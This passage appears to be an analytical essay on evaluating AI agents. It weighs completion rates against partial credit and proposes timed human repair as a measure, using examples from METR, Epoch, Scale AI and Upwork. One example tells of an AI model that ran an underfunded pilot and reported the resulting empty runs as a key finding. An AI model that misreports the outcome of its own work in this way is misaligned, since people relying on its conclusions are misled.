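If failing any one task makes the output worthless, each q is the probability of doing that task properly, and multiplying them gives the chance of completing the whole job. The completion rate then directly measures expected value. If an agent's completion rate rises steeply, so does the value of its work, even if it improved only gradually at each task.

The same improvement also adds more value when the rest of the work is good. Suppose an agent raises its quality on one of 20 tasks from 0.5 to 0.99. The expected value of the product rises by 7% of the full value if the agent's quality on each of the other 19 tasks is 0.9, and by 40% if it is 0.99.

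Kremer's formula also covers flaws that only reduce a product's value. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or it could mean work that always leaves the product with 95% of its value. With 20 such tasks, the expected value is 36% of the full value in both cases. In the first case, 36% of the products are perfect and the rest are worthless. In the second, every product is worth 36% of the full value and none is perfect, so a strict pass/fail score would be zero. Multiplying the qualities therefore does not justify pass/fail scoring unless the flaws also make the product worthless.

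### Work that a person can repair

If a flaw is easy to repair, the only loss is the time it takes to fix, even if the work would have been useless without the repair. A maintainer can add missing documentation before merging a patch, for example, whereas nobody could replace the Challenger's seal after launch.

Let T be the time a person would need to do the job from scratch, C the time to check the agent's draft and R the time to repair it. The person can also discard the draft and start again, so the time saved is

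T − C − min(R, T).

In METR's first study, the work took about 78 minutes without a draft (T), and repairing code that passed the tests took 26 minutes (R). If checking takes another 10 minutes, each draft saves 42 minutes, or 54% of the time, even though none is ready to merge. If a later agent's drafts are ready 80% of the time and the others still need 26 minutes of repair, the average saving rises to about 63 minutes, or 81%. The time saved grows by half, while the completion rate rises from zero to 80%.

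Real savings may be smaller. METR took its 18 issues from an earlier trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. Those developers were working alongside AI rather than repairing finished drafts, so the trial doesn't directly contradict the repair estimates. But it shows that code that looks nearly finished may not save any time.

The effort needed for repair also depends heavily on the flaw. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Correcting the budget would take a moment, but someone would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

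A client might be able to fix some of an agent's substandard work, but some failed submissions leave nothing to repair. In an early round of the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects, Scale AI found that the best agent completed only 2.5% of them. Among the failed submissions, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including cut-off videos and empty folders.

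### When completion is the right thing to count

Completion is the right measure if the work takes effect, or another program uses it, before anyone can repair it. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account has failed, even if it filled in every other field correctly.

Completion also matters most when checking or repairing the work takes as long as doing it. Wei's sums are an example, because people usually check a sum by doing it again.

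A company that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs to know quite precisely how often the work is ready to use. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds every flaw, and a missed flaw adds eight hours of work compared with one caught in time. Skipping the check saves time on average only if the agent's work is ready more than about 98% of the time. Neither a high partial score nor a handful of successful runs can show whether the agent has reached that level.

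Even at that threshold, the agent's usefulness doesn't jump. At 98%, checking and not checking cost the same, so the company gains nothing by stopping the checks at that point, but gains more as the agent improves. I think this weakens the strongest argument for pass/fail scoring. A jump in completion is an equally large jump in usefulness when unfinished work is worthless, but usefulness rises more gradually when someone can check and repair the work.

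Epoch's chart-making task shows that an agent can be worth using even when it is well short of perfectly reliable. Fable 5.1's charts are acceptable most of the time, and people can see a bad one at a glance and ask for another.

### Timing the repair

Alongside completion and partial credit, evaluators could also measure human repair time, which is how long a qualified person would need to find and fix everything that stops the work from being used. Unlike a rubric score, this doesn't require anyone to choose weights, because a flaw that takes an hour to fix counts for more than one that takes a minute.

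Someone still has to decide what counts as finished. In 2025, missing tests added to METR's repair times, but under the 2026 rules they wouldn't have. One way to decide is to separate the flaws that people must fix from those they can leave. *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, from People Managing People, describes a study of 322 real freelance jobs by the freelance marketplace Upwork. Upwork had experts write 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and sort them into critical, important, optional and pitfall.

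Repair time also depends on who does the repair. Contractors can be many times slower than maintainers, as they were on METR's own software, so a contractor's repair time can't be compared with a maintainer's time from scratch. A fair test would randomly assign people with similar experience either to repair the agent's draft or to do the job from scratch. No one would do both on the same task, because they would learn from the first attempt.

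The clock should start when the repairer first opens the draft, so that it counts the time spent reading the work and looking for mistakes, and it should keep running if they give up and start again. A second person, who doesn't know how the work was produced, should then review the finished versions from both groups. Without that review, a careless repairer who missed half the flaws would make the agent look better.

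METR has already collected part of this information. Its maintainers recorded how long they spent reviewing each patch and estimated how long they would need to write a proper one from scratch, but they didn't repair the patches. METR suggests that a future study could compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

Timed repairs are expensive, so a large benchmark would probably need to estimate repair time for most runs. Epoch AI did something similar in its study of 7,524 merged pull requests to OpenAI's Codex, using three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would take to reproduce each change without AI. Estimating repair time is harder, because the model also has to find what is wrong with the work. Researchers would need to check the estimates against a sample of timed repairs, especially for drafts with serious errors that are easy to miss.
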